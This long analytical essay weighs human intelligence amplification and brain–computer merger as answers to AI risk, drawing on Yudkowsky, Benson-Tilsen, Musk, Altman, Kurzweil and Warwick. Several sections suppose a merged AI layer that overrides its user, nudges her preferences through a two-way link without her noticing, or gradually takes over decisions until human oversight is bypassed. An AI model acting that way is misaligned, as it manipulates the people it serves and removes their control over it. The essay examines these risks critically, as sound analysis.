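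Evolved rivalry plays no part in the antinatalist's decision. Antinatalists often start from pity for those who suffer, so an amplified person with Nightingale's virtues could be as dangerous as one with Hitler's vices. But most antinatalists would never kill for their view. Danaher's example therefore works only if amplification strengthens a person's reasoning while weakening the ordinary reluctance to kill, and he gives no reason to expect that reluctance to weaken.

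In *Superintelligence 14*, members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book disagreed about augmentation. One noted that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically, and concluded that an engineered AI with years of testing might be safer to augment than a human mind. Another argued that enhanced people would have a reason to behave well. Just as parents do not want children who will turn on them, enhanced people who expect to create still more capable successors will want those successors to respect their makers. They would therefore have an interest in upholding that norm by respecting their own makers. This interest is probably weak, since someone who designs her successors can try to make them loyal to her alone.

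### Upgrading a brain without breaking it

In 2009, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave more detailed reasons for expecting upgrades to go wrong. Evolution tested each part of the brain only in combination with the other parts as they are now, so a change to one may upset the rest. He thought the brain could tolerate little change, since a subtle chemical imbalance seems able to cause psychosis.

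One of Yudkowsky's examples is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs most kinds of thinking but leaves people talkative and extremely sociable. Children with the syndrome lack the normal fear of strangers. Yudkowsky took up the suggestion that the front of the brain has too much influence in these people because regions at the back have shrunk. If that is right, changing the proportions of a brain can unintentionally change how someone feels about others. The effect here is friendliness, but a different change might have the opposite effect. The sociability may also have other explanations, such as the extra practice that people with the syndrome get at the one thing they do well.

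Yudkowsky worried most about a long series of changes. If, for illustration, each upgrade had a 95 percent chance of leaving a person's values intact, ten in a row would do so only about 60 percent of the time. He also expected the brain to become more fragile as it moved further from the conditions it evolved for. The person might not notice their values changing, because goals can shift a little at a time. He thought an AI that malfunctioned would most likely kill everyone, whereas botched human upgrading might produce insane gods who ruled over others for ever.

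People's goals also drift over an ordinary life, and most people are content with the result. But their contentment is little comfort to the people their new goals might harm. Ana, the hospital manager whose merger left her with contempt for dementia patients, would presumably approve of her new values even though the ward would be closed.

In 2009 Yudkowsky preferred a carefully designed AI that could work out how to upgrade people safely. According to the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he has since come to see amplification as a way, or even the main way, for humanity to survive AI, provided that people can first delay AI for a while. Yudkowsky has become much more pessimistic about AI, which can make amplified humans look safer by comparison even though the brain is no less fragile than it was.

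### The dispute over human intelligence amplification

Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute working on how to stop AI from destroying humanity. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and he doubts that anybody is. He now works on ways to produce smarter people. In his titles, "HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification and "X-risk" for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

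His survey *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of creating many people who are seven standard deviations above average, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. He expects to approach this goal by selecting or editing the genes of future children. He thinks little of brain–computer interfaces, because programmers do not know what signals would improve the brain's thinking and because current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. But much of what he says about character and power would also apply to people with implants, if implants ever made them that capable.

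He thinks value drift, where a human-like mind ends up with distorted or alien values, is a much greater danger in brain emulation than in the other methods. The deep brain structures most involved in values are more varied than the cortex and would take more work to model. An emulation project might therefore reproduce someone's reasoning before it could reproduce what she cares about. The same could happen to people who replace their brains with devices piece by piece, so the more completely people merge with machines, the less reassuring it is that they started out human.

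Benson-Tilsen's case for amplification starts from the claim that humanity would not be safer from AI if people were less intelligent. He also finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence is the safest, and infers that a higher one would probably be safer. He argues that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones, since anyone can cut into a patient but few people can make the patient better. A society with millions of geniuses working on cancer and ageing would have less reason to gamble on AI, and AI developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously smarter than them.

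Benson-Tilsen's case depends on wide access, much as Vinge's did. Strong moral majorities normally regulate people who deviate from them. If only a few people have a powerful technology, they might begin to deviate, or a minority that already deviates might capture it. Wide access would strengthen the majority as well.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026) lists every reason Benson-Tilsen can think of for believing that amplification would make things worse. He does not accept all of them, but says that some give him pause. One, a reply to his own test, is that the present level of intelligence may be the best one because society's ways of restraining dangerous behaviour have adapted to it. Schools, friends and police would be worse at dealing with extremely unusual minds, and might fail to teach them values, notice when they were lying or punish them.

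He also gives reasons the early users might be worse than average. People who ignore warnings about a technology may be reckless or selfish in other ways. Being the smartest people around could make them overconfident. Persecution could make them antisocial, much as de Garis expected persecution to drive Cyborgs towards the Cosmists. If they formed a close community, they might make the same mistakes and do less to correct one another.

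Benson-Tilsen compares capability without wisdom to a three-year-old who suddenly has the strength of an adult. Unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, the result would be disastrous. Amplification would favour traits that are easy to measure, chiefly IQ, and could increase capability without wisdom. A reader added that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are trying to do anything about the danger from AI. That is weak evidence of poor judgement, because many may have considered the danger and disagreed about it, and it is no evidence that they would dominate anyone.

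McAleese suggests that enhanced researchers would help AI safety more than AI itself, since engineers can build AI by trial and error, while making it safe requires foresight. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons to expect the reverse. Work on more powerful AI divides easily among many teams, and each new idea leads to others. Safety work has to proceed more in sequence, and depends on patience and humility as well as IQ. On this view, a few extraordinary minds would help safety most, while people who are merely very bright would also speed up AI. This conflicts with Vinge's preference for wide access, because the small group of geniuses who would help most with AI safety resembles his sinister elite.

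Benson-Tilsen still expects amplification to reduce the risk overall, but he assumes that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) without first solving alignment. Almost any human elite is preferable to that. McAleese cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. Readers whose own estimate is closer to Ord's have more reason to worry about the elite.

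Amplified humans may also arrive too late to matter. A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a proposal from March 2026, objected that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* replies that people should not be so confident that AGI will arrive within a decade or two, and that other strong methods are not obviously faster than genetic ones.

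An implant that amplified adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, argues that if AI improves rapidly while brains remain much the same, a combination of the two becomes basically an AI system. The person's good character would then protect others only if she still set the goals, could overrule the machine, and understood what it was doing well enough to know when to overrule it.

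### Screening 200 people

If character matters so much, the organisers of an amplification programme could try to select for it. As an invented example of what selection might achieve, suppose that 1 percent of candidates would become domineering after amplification, and that a programme amplifies 200 people. If each case is independent, the chance that all 200 turn out well is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one domineering person is about 87 percent.

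Now suppose that a screening test catches nine in ten of the people who would become domineering. They then make up about 0.1 percent of those who pass, and the chance of at least one among 200 is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18 percent. The test would have to catch about 99.5 percent of them to bring that chance below 1 percent. If the programme kept the original test but grew to 2,000 people, the chance would rise to about 86 percent.

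No one has such a test. It would have to predict what people will be like after a change no one has yet gone through, and candidates would have a strong incentive to give the answers the testers wanted. A comment in *We have to Upgrade* suggests that brain interfaces might let American and Chinese leaders verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty. A similar device might catch candidates who lied about their intentions, but not those who meant well and then changed, and in genetic programmes there would be nobody to question beforehand. Benson-Tilsen sets selection aside because he thinks restricting access would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, so he assumes amplification will be open to everyone.

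How alarming the 87 percent is depends on whether one domineering person could prevail over the rest. Any group of 200 surgeons or generals probably includes several domineering people, and colleagues, courts and voters usually restrain them. An amplified domineering person would face 199 others of similar ability as well as the rest of humanity. If it took ten such people acting together to overpower everyone else, the chance that the 200 included that many would be about 1 in 25,000, even without screening.

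A single amplified person might be able to dominate everyone else if a small lead grew quickly into a large one. The first person amplified could use her new abilities to improve herself again before anyone caught up, as in Vinge's hard takeoff. If others could copy each improvement within a few months, she would be much less likely to dominate them. Whether one person can prevail also determines whether wide access is a good idea. If no one can, each additional amplified person strengthens the majority that can resist, but if someone can, each is another chance of disaster.

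The calculation also treats the 200 people as independent, which they might not be. Suppose they all use the same implant, and a flaw in it has a 1 percent chance of making all of them domineering and otherwise does nothing. The average number of domineering people is still two, and the chance of having any falls from 87 percent to 1 percent. But if the flaw does take effect, there will be no other amplified people left to resist them.

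A fault in an AI model's motives is present in every copy of the model, so the copies could all go wrong together. People with different upbringings, countries and beliefs are less likely to do so. That variety may be a better reason to trust amplified humans than any one person's good character, but they could lose it by relying on the same device or joining their minds.

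## The proposal by Musk and Altman to merge with AI for safety

Vinge and Benson-Tilsen hoped that amplified people would manage AI better than ordinary people can. Elon Musk and Sam Altman instead want to join people to the AI itself, so that humanity never faces it as a separate rival. Both men have a stake in AI and in the technology for joining people to it. Musk's companies make AI and implants, while Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and co-founded Merge Labs.

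### The case for merging

Musk explained his version to the writer Tim Urban, who published it in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). Musk pictures the mind in layers. The limbic system, a group of deep brain structures involved in emotion, supplies basic wants. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, plans and reasons, and much of that work goes toward satisfying those wants. Phones and computers already amount to a third layer, but people can only reach it slowly, through their fingers. With a much faster connection, AI could become part of this third layer and serve the other two.

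Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that talking to a human would be like talking to a tree for an AI that communicates at trillions of bits a second. He thinks a faster link between brains and computers would help keep AI in line with what people want. He also wants a great many people to have such a link, so that power over AI does not end up with a few.

Altman is more concerned about conflict. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he argues that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces will all arrive unless people destroy themselves first. He expects conflict if two species both want to be dominant, so he would like "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he describes, people serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away,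 just as the small program that starts a computer hands over to a larger one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that humans will merge with AI. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects microscopic robots to connect the cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, which would extend it much as evolution enlarged the cortex of our ancestors. He expects the artificial part to eventually do nearly all the thinking, at which point de Garis's Terrans would regard a Cyborg as a machine. This does not trouble Kurzweil, because he thinks a person is a pattern of information that can continue in a different material.

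These three versions add up to a reasonable argument. Competition makes strong AI very hard to stop. An AI with its own goals and no need for people would be dangerous, but one that existed only as part of a person could take its goals from that person and would share their fate. If nearly everyone had such an AI, nobody could easily dominate the rest. Stopping AI by force would also have serious drawbacks. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in favour of speeding up human–machine fusion, warns that the necessary limits would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion.

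By Altman's reasoning, two groups that both want to be dominant are bound to clash, so a merger that includes only part of humanity would create a new pair of rivals. De Garis made much the same complaint about Cyborgs who hoped to prevent the war he predicted. Altman wrote that the world would need to coordinate and that this takes time, but he offered no plan for people who refuse to merge. Putting everybody on one team also doesn't make its members care about each other, as civil wars show.

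### What the companies are building

Neuralink is furthest along. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company announced in late November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it launch LINK, the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted BCI. A pivotal trial gathers the main evidence a company needs to seek approval to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible, but Neuralink has not announced how many people it will enrol or how long the trial will last. More than 30 people have taken part in its studies so far. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives the number at the end of January as 21 and lists trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates.

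In October Neuralink released early results from its trial for people who have lost their speech. One participant reached 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8 percent, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). A man with ALS who used a different implant at home for thousands of hours averaged 56 words a minute. Two days after the results came out, Musk promised that within a few years the output of Neuralink's device would vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing.

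Merge Labs is at a much earlier stage. It came out of secrecy on January 15, 2026, and Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes its plans. Electrodes detect only the nerve cells close to them, and even ambitious implants go only a few millimetres into the brain. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres deep and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across. That is too coarse to separate neighbouring nerve cells, so Merge Labs wants to add proteins to the cells that would make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. The device might at first sit on the membrane around the brain and later move outside the head.

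The founders would not tell Core Memory how the proteins would get into the brain. Gene therapy is the obvious candidate, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes the company as thinking "in decades rather than years".

Reports disagree about how much of Merge Labs' funding came from OpenAI. УНІАН's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a Ukrainian news story, gives $250 million as OpenAI's contribution alone. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that the company is "participating" in the funding round but gives no sum. Core Memory, whose reporter interviewed the founders, gives $252 million as the total from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the game developer Gabe Newell and others,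 and Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) gives the same total. OpenAI therefore contributed only part of the $252 million. Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*, reports that its share was the largest, but The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* notes that the exact size is unknown.

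In September 2026 Kurzweil joined Subsense, a company that wants to use nanoparticles to make a brain interface that doesn't require surgery. The particles would help a device exchange signals with nerve cells, and would be far simpler than the robots in his book.

OpenAI's announcement describes brain interfaces as a natural way for anyone to use AI, and does not present Merge Labs as a protection against AI. Alex Blania, another co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that a brain interface is as important as human-level AI because it would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience. That may be a good reason to build one, but Altman gave a different reason in 2017.

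The timetable is a problem for anyone who still wants to merge with AI for safety. УНІАН reports that Neuralink plans to give implants to healthy people by 2030, and Merge Labs expects to take longer. If strong AI arrives before a good interface, people will have to make the AI safe without merging. The interface will come too late if they fail, and if they succeed, they will no longer need it for protection, although it might still help them keep up with AI.

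### How much a person could steer

Even if the interface arrives in time and works, a merged person remains in charge only if the human part can direct the artificial part, and people make decisions slowly. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reviewed tasks ranging from typing to feats of memory and found that people perform them at around 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

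*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure measures the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. A typist's choice of key counts as information because it changes the outcome, but slight differences in how the finger moves towards the same key add no information.

People take in far more information than they put out. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives Zheng and Meister's figure for the senses as about a billion bits a second, 100 million times the rate of behaviour, which is about 10. It also gives a rate of about 39 bits a second for speech, which hardly varies across 17 languages because speakers of faster languages pack less information into each syllable. Much of what people say is predictable, however. When *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to take account of the preceding words, ordinary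 English conversation came out at about 13 bits a second, much closer to the figure for behaviour. This is an average over a few seconds of casual talk, and some seconds carry much more.

Implants have now reached the same range. In an October post reproduced by the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026), Neuralink reported a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits a second, which it says is better than most able-bodied people manage. Neuralink trained the decoding software on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain activity. Łysoń (2026) explains in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that much of that data had gone unused because nobody had labelled it in detail.

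According to Tesla Mag, an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second. Most of the older BrainGate implants fell well short of ordinary mouse control, so the Neuralink record is the best evidence yet that an implant could outperform human hands. However, the advantage is small, and the comparison is between a record and an average.

A rival company, Paradromics, has reported a much higher rate. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200 bits a second on a preclinical benchmark, compared with about 10 for electrodes on the brain's surface and 1 for a device inside a blood vessel. But the benchmark measures how much information the hardware can carry, and no human volunteer was making decisions. A faster link may only shorten the time it takes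 to transmit a decision after someone has made it.

If an AI component made 1,000 yes-or-no choices a second on a person's behalf, with either answer equally likely to be the one she wants, she could settle at most ten of them, or 1 percent, at 10 bits a second. The component would have to settle the rest without her. Even if she could decide at the 39 bits a second measured for speech, she would settle less than 4 percent.

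The human part looks hopeless here largely because the calculation assumes that both answers are equally likely. A component that knows her well could predict most of her answers. If it guesses right 99 percent of the time, the uncertainty in each choice falls to about 0.08 bits, and the 1,000 choices need about 81 bits a second from her. If it is right 99.9 percent of the time, they need about 11, which is close to what people manage. Picking out the one bad choice in a batch of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

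She would still have to find the bad choice. If it took her one second to understand each decision, checking one second's worth of the component's work would take nearly 17 minutes. An implant that fed the information straight into her brain might help, but no one knows how to do that, and she would still have to think about what she received.

She could also steer by setting goals and leaving the details to the component. One minute of conversation at 13 bits a second carries 780 bits, enough in principle to pick one plan out of more than 10^234. Heads of large organisations already direct thousands of people by talking to a few of them. A slow person can therefore steer a fast machine if it understands and follows her instructions. An ordinary keyboard may then be fast enough, and a faster link won't correct a machine that misunderstands or disobeys her. This is a serious problem for Musk's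 version of the proposal, which treats the speed of the connection as the main thing to fix.

There are two objections to the figure of 10 bits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports a comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of the information a person handles. Perhaps people could learn to control an AI as they control their legs, without attending to each muscle. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that the existing estimates come from people using natural bodies and fixed interfaces, so a new kind of output might raise them. These are good reasons not to treat 10 bits as a fixed limit. However, people ought to deliberate over the decisions that matter most to others, such as whether to close a hospital ward.

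### The limbic comparison

Musk uses the limbic system as a comparison to argue that a slow, simple part of a mind can keep a faster, cleverer part working for it. The comparison leaves out why this works in the brain. The limbic system and the cortex grow from the same embryo, have dense connections in both directions, and depend on the same heart and lungs. The cortex cannot survive on its own, and it never had independent goals that someone then had to align.

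A strong AI differs in all these ways. Its developers train it before it meets the person it will serve, and the same model can serve millions of others or run without being connected to anyone. Injury to her body does not damage it, and nothing in its design forces it to defer to her if their aims differ.

The cortex does not always serve our feelings. People go on hunger strike, keep vows of celibacy and walk into burning buildings despite strong feelings to the contrary. If planning can override hunger and fear for the sake of an idea, a third layer that plans much better might override the person. Neuroscientists would also object to separating emotion from reasoning so neatly, since both involve many regions of the brain working together.

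A defender of Musk could answer that engineers can make the AI layer depend on its user by giving it no goals apart from hers, making it stop when she dies or disconnects it, and training it on her reactions. These measures would help, and some sound feasible. But giving an AI no goals apart from its user's means solving all or most of the alignment problem, and people who could do that could build a safe AI without connecting it to anybody's brain.

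### Pressure to bypass the human part

Even an obedient AI might gradually leave its human partner with little to do, because waiting for her slows the work. Suppose a job would take her ten hours, and the AI works 100 times as fast. If she keeps one hour of the work for herself, the AI does the rest in a little over five minutes. Together they finish in about 65 minutes, while a competitor who leaves everything to the AI finishes in six.

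Better AI makes this worse for her. If the AI becomes twice as fast, the pair saves less than three minutes and still takes over an hour, while the competitor needs only three minutes. The pair then takes about 21 times as long as the competitor, up from about 11 times. An implant that cut her hour of work to half an hour would help, but the next improvement in AI would soon cancel the gain.

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy discuss this pressure in their survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). They cite de Garis's argument that the biological part of a hybrid would become insignificant, and note that Kurzweil, although he favours merger, thought it would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades. They also discuss Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over one mental skill after another to external modules because those who did so would outcompete those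 who refused. People would then give away the human part's power gradually, through steps that each made sense by themselves, without anyone having to seize it.

Whether this happens depends on how much the human part contributes, and studies of people working with AI without implants already provide some evidence. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Teams did best at creating content and worst at making decisions, which is discouraging for a proposal that depends on people continuing to make the decisions.

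Many of those experiments paired simple systems with people who had little practice using them, so a close partnership might work better. Human–computer chess teams, which Vinge recommended in 1993, beat strong computers for some years, but chess programs are now so good that a human partner adds very little.

The same could happen to a partnership in mathematics. A mathematician might guide an AI towards the proof of a hard conjecture, and the AI might then work too fast for her to follow the last stages.

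Her guidance would have mattered, but she would have fallen behind before the end even with no competitor forcing her out. Sending her thoughts to the AI faster would not obviously have helped her follow what it was doing.

Falling behind AI would do no harm if a computer could check the result. Suppose the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it, but she could rely on the software instead. Where people can state exactly what they want and a program can test for it, they can let AI work much faster than they can follow, but nobody has a program that can test whether a budget is fair or a war is just.

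Law could also protect the human part. A state can require a doctor to sign a prescription or a judge to decide a sentence, however long it takes. Customers may pay more for a service if a person takes responsibility for it. Legal requirements work best when every competitor has to obey them. Rival states are more likely to abandon them, particularly in war, and requiring a signature does little good if people sign without reading. It is also unclear why the rules would require merger, since a judge can overrule an AI on a screen as easily as one merged with her brain.

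The bypassing objection is therefore strongest where rivals compete on speed, as trading firms and armies do, because they lose a great deal by waiting for a person. It is weaker for courts, which lose little by waiting.

### Importing the AI's aims

Merger could also give a badly aligned AI direct influence over its user's decisions. In Musk's picture, the cortex serves the limbic system partly because it can feel what the limbic system wants. But a two-way link would let the AI influence the user too. If the AI's goals differed from hers, it could make its preferred option feel slightly more attractive, as the update to Daniel's implant did, without having to persuade her in words she could stop and examine. The AI's maker or an intruder could use the link in the same way.

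Altman wrote in his post that the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. The algorithms did what their creators told them to do, he wrote, but in ways no human could have worked out. He found them very hard to resist and had become extremely addicted to the internet. If this is what early merging looks like, machines have been steering people for a third party's benefit, which is odd evidence for making the connection closer.

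One could reply that those algorithms served advertisers, and that an AI layer working for its user could protect her from them, perhaps by warning her that a feed was making her angry or by blocking it. That seems plausible, but an assistant on her phone could do the same. She would also need to know that the AI really served her interests, which is harder to check with an implant. If she suspects her phone of manipulating her, she can leave it in a drawer for a week and see whether she thinks differently. An implant that her thoughts pass through might prevent her from ever forming that suspicion.

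Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the danger depended on the design. If engineers built an extension with the same basic architecture as a human brain, and the brain grew into it gradually, the person might stay roughly human and keep her values. Connecting to a program very unlike a brain might change how the brain worked, and even smaller differences might lead to "cyborg values" that ordinary people do not share. Today's strong AI systems have an architecture very unlike a brain's, although learning from human writing may give them something like human values.

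Under their distinction, "merge" can mean either adding a brain-like extension or connecting to an existing AI. The extension would be safer, but no company is close to building one, and it might be less capable than the AI it was meant to keep up with. Connecting to an existing AI would provide the capability sooner, but it would also bring in whatever aims that AI has.

### Whether the person would survive

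The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different problem in *Artificial You* (2019). People who merge with AI to survive its arrival assume that they will still exist afterwards, and she doubts they can be sure of this. In a newspaper article the same year, she argued that merging with AI could amount to suicide for the human mind.

Her main target is patternism, Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern of information processing. She points out that if a computer ran a perfect copy of someone's mind while the original was still alive, there would be two people with the same pattern. Two different people can't both be the original, so having the same pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person. Patternists could add that the pattern must also continue without branching. But radical enhancement changes the pattern itself, so they would still need to say how much change a person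 can survive, and nobody has a convincing answer to that.

The usual reply is that everybody changes enormously between the ages of two and forty, yet nobody thinks the child has died, and gradual enhancement might be no different. But a forty-year-old still has the brain she was born with, however much it has developed. If she replaced it piece by piece, she would no longer have it. If survival depends on the living brain, gradual replacement is less noticeable than sudden replacement but kills her just as surely.

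Schneider's objection is much stronger against Kurzweil's version than against Musk's. On most theories of personal identity, the original person survives when a removable AI layer is added to her intact brain, although she may have little left to do. The objection would be stronger if people relied on the layer so heavily that their brains deteriorated, or if they began to replace brain tissue as well.

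Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, reply that survival in the strict sense is not what matters. If someone with my memories and concerns carries on after me, that may be about as good as living. People without implants might agree for a different reason, because they need the merged person to treat them decently whether or not she is the same individual who had the operation. But their main reason to trust her was that they knew the person who had the operation. If the operation produced somebody new, her predecessor's decades of good behaviour would be weaker evidence about her, and she might not feel bound by that person's promises.

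Doubt about whether a person survives merging could also affect who merges. Someone who takes Schneider's objection seriously has a strong reason to stay unaugmented. Clinical trials could not reassure her, because a successor with her memories would report that the procedure had gone well even if she had not survived it. Altman's single team would then lack some of the people who had thought most carefully about joining it.

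## What people with implants report about themselves and their devices

Some people already have electronics connected to their nerves or brains, and a few have described at length how the devices affected them. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), is unusual among them because he was healthy and wanted to go beyond normal human abilities. He came to believe that people with more powerful implants might see everyone else as animals. Patients who received implants for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or paralysis talk mostly about themselves and their illness.

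### Warwick's two implants

In August 1998 a doctor pushed a glass capsule, 22 millimetres long and 4 wide, into Warwick's upper left arm. It was a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, similar to the chip in a door pass. Warwick explains in *Upgrading Humans via Implants* that it had no battery. When he passed close to a coil carrying an electric current, the tag's antenna picked up enough power to transmit a code. A computer at the University of Reading recognised the code, opened doors for him, switched on lights and said "Hello Professor Warwick" at the entrance.

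Warwick's tag stayed in for nine days and was not connected to his nerves, but he has said that he soon felt it was part of his body and grew attached to the computer linked to it. The literary scholar Peter Otto notes in *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe* (2008) that the tag would have worked just as well in his hand. Other critics told Warwick that a smartcard could do the same job. According to Boran, in *Where man and machine will meet*, he agreed but said that the point was to send a signal from inside the body and that the experiment was partly philosophical.

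His attachment may have been real, but it is weak evidence of merger. People become fond of cars and wedding rings too. If a device that does no more than a door pass can feel like part of the body, that feeling is a poor measure of how closely a person and a machine work together.

Warwick's second implant did connect to his nerves. In March 2002, surgeons in Oxford drove an array of 100 electrodes into the median nerve of his left arm, just below the wrist. This nerve carries commands to the hand and sensations from it. Wires ran under the skin to a connector on the outside of his arm, and the array stayed in place for 96 days. He gives his fullest account of the experiments in *Superhuman Enhancements via Implants* (2020).

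He first had to learn to notice the electrical pulses. Wearing a blindfold, he heard a click and said whether a pulse had come with it. After a week he was right 70 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent, and after two weeks he was always right, though he told Boran that it took six weeks to recognise the pulses reliably. His team then connected the array to ultrasonic sensors on a baseball cap, so that the pulses came faster as an object got closer. He could find his way around a cluttered laboratory blindfolded, though more slowly than he normally walked. When a colleague suddenly moved a board towards him, he was frightened before he knew what it was.

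The array could also detect his movements. He opened and closed his hand to choose wheelchair commands from a menu and to switch a group of small robots between friendly and aggressive behaviour. From New York, he opened and closed a robot hand in Reading over the internet, while pulses indicated how hard its fingers were gripping. The short delay did not seem to be a problem for his brain. This experiment affected him more than any other, and he wrote that it made him realise how powerful a person becomes when a network extends the nervous system.

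Finally, Warwick exchanged signals with his wife, Irena, who had fine needles in a nerve in her own arm. Each time she closed her hand, he felt a pulse and shouted "Yes". The link also worked in the other direction, and observers counted no mistakes. Warwick regards the exchange as a first step towards communication by thought. Otto calls it rudimentary Morse code, and notes that Warwick described the pulses as "deliciously sexy" while Irena was in pain.

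Irena's pain matters for the risk argument because Warwick could tell through the link that his wife had closed her hand, but not how she felt. Vinge suggested that highly augmented minds might draw the line between self and other according to the speed of the connection, and one might hope that linked people would at least feel for each other. Irena could have told Warwick more by speaking than she did through this link, though a much richer connection might have conveyed her feelings.

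### From a part-machine brain to contempt

In *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), Warwick warned that cyborgs might act against the interests of humanity. His later articles give three main reasons.

*Transhumanism* (2016) argues that someone wearing glasses with a computer in them is still an autonomous human being, but that once a computer is part of the brain, a purely human brain no longer makes the person's moral decisions. It adds that if the computer is on a network, the person also gives up some independence and might become a mere node.

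Warwick then suggests that such a brain might calculate instantly, search the internet, sense infrared light, understand hundreds of dimensions and exchange thoughts with other brains. Speech would seem slow and full of errors by comparison. In *The disappearing human–machine divide* (2013), he imagines having such an implant and says he would probably not regard people without one "very highly" and might dismiss their opinions as trivial.

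His last reason is that people cage other animals, destroy their habitats and keep them as pets. In 2016 he asked whether augmented people would see the rest of humanity the way people now see cows or chimpanzees, and in 2020 he wrote that the best an ordinary human could hope for might be to become a pet.

The first reason is not enough to support the conclusion. Warwick estimates that at least 600,000 people have cochlear implants, which send electrical signals directly to the auditory nerve. These people learn much of what they know about others' needs and feelings through a machine, and nobody has suggested that this makes them look down on people who hear naturally. Warwick could reply that cochlear implants mostly restore an ability, whereas he is talking about new ones. But then the new abilities would be what leads augmented people to look down on others, and it would hardly matter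 that part of the brain is a machine.

New abilities do not necessarily lead to contempt either. Parents communicate far better than their newborn babies, yet most are devoted to them. Some brilliant people despise the less brilliant, but others spend their lives teaching them. Warwick needs a reason other than the speed of thought communication to expect contempt to be the common reaction after augmentation.

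The comparison with animals is also unclear, because how people treat an animal depends heavily on whether they want to eat it, live with it or use its land. They treat dogs much better than pigs, although pigs are probably about as intelligent. Augmented people would not want unaugmented people for food, and most would have parents, friends and perhaps children without implants, but they might still want other people's land or electricity. Warwick is right that terrible treatment is possible, since people have enslaved others whose brains were no different from their own, but that history is no reason to think an implant would cause it.

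His own experience adds little support. The array was in his arm, no AI was connected to his brain, and he was one enthusiast with good reason to find the experiment important. When he writes about contempt, he is predicting how he would feel with a far better implant, not reporting how he felt during those 96 days.

Warwick also seems to have had the idea before he had an implant. In *March of the Machines* (1997), quoted in Sawday's *Upgrading Humans* (2008), he asked why machines far more intelligent than people should listen to us. He later made nearly the same argument about augmented humans, asking Boran why they should listen to what humans have to say. The argument was stronger for robots, because a robot need never have been a child, loved anybody or depended on a human body.

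Sawday, a cultural historian, criticizes Warwick for imagining two hostile kinds of being that cannot understand each other. He calls this a pseudo-Darwinian fantasy because, he argues, people have been fused with their tools since someone first scraped a bone with a flint. Otto makes a similar point using Andy Clark's extended mind thesis, which treats some outside resources as parts of the mind. If tools outside the body count, Otto writes, there were cyborgs many thousands of years before Warwick called himself the first.

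These critics give a good reason to doubt that an implant creates a new species, but they offer less reassurance about power. Guns and ocean-going ships were tools too, and they helped some people conquer others who were just as human. *Cyborgs r us* (2004) objects more usefully that most of the tools a cyborg might have built in could equally be carried or worn. People who refuse surgery could then have much the same abilities, and the gap that worries Warwick might never appear.

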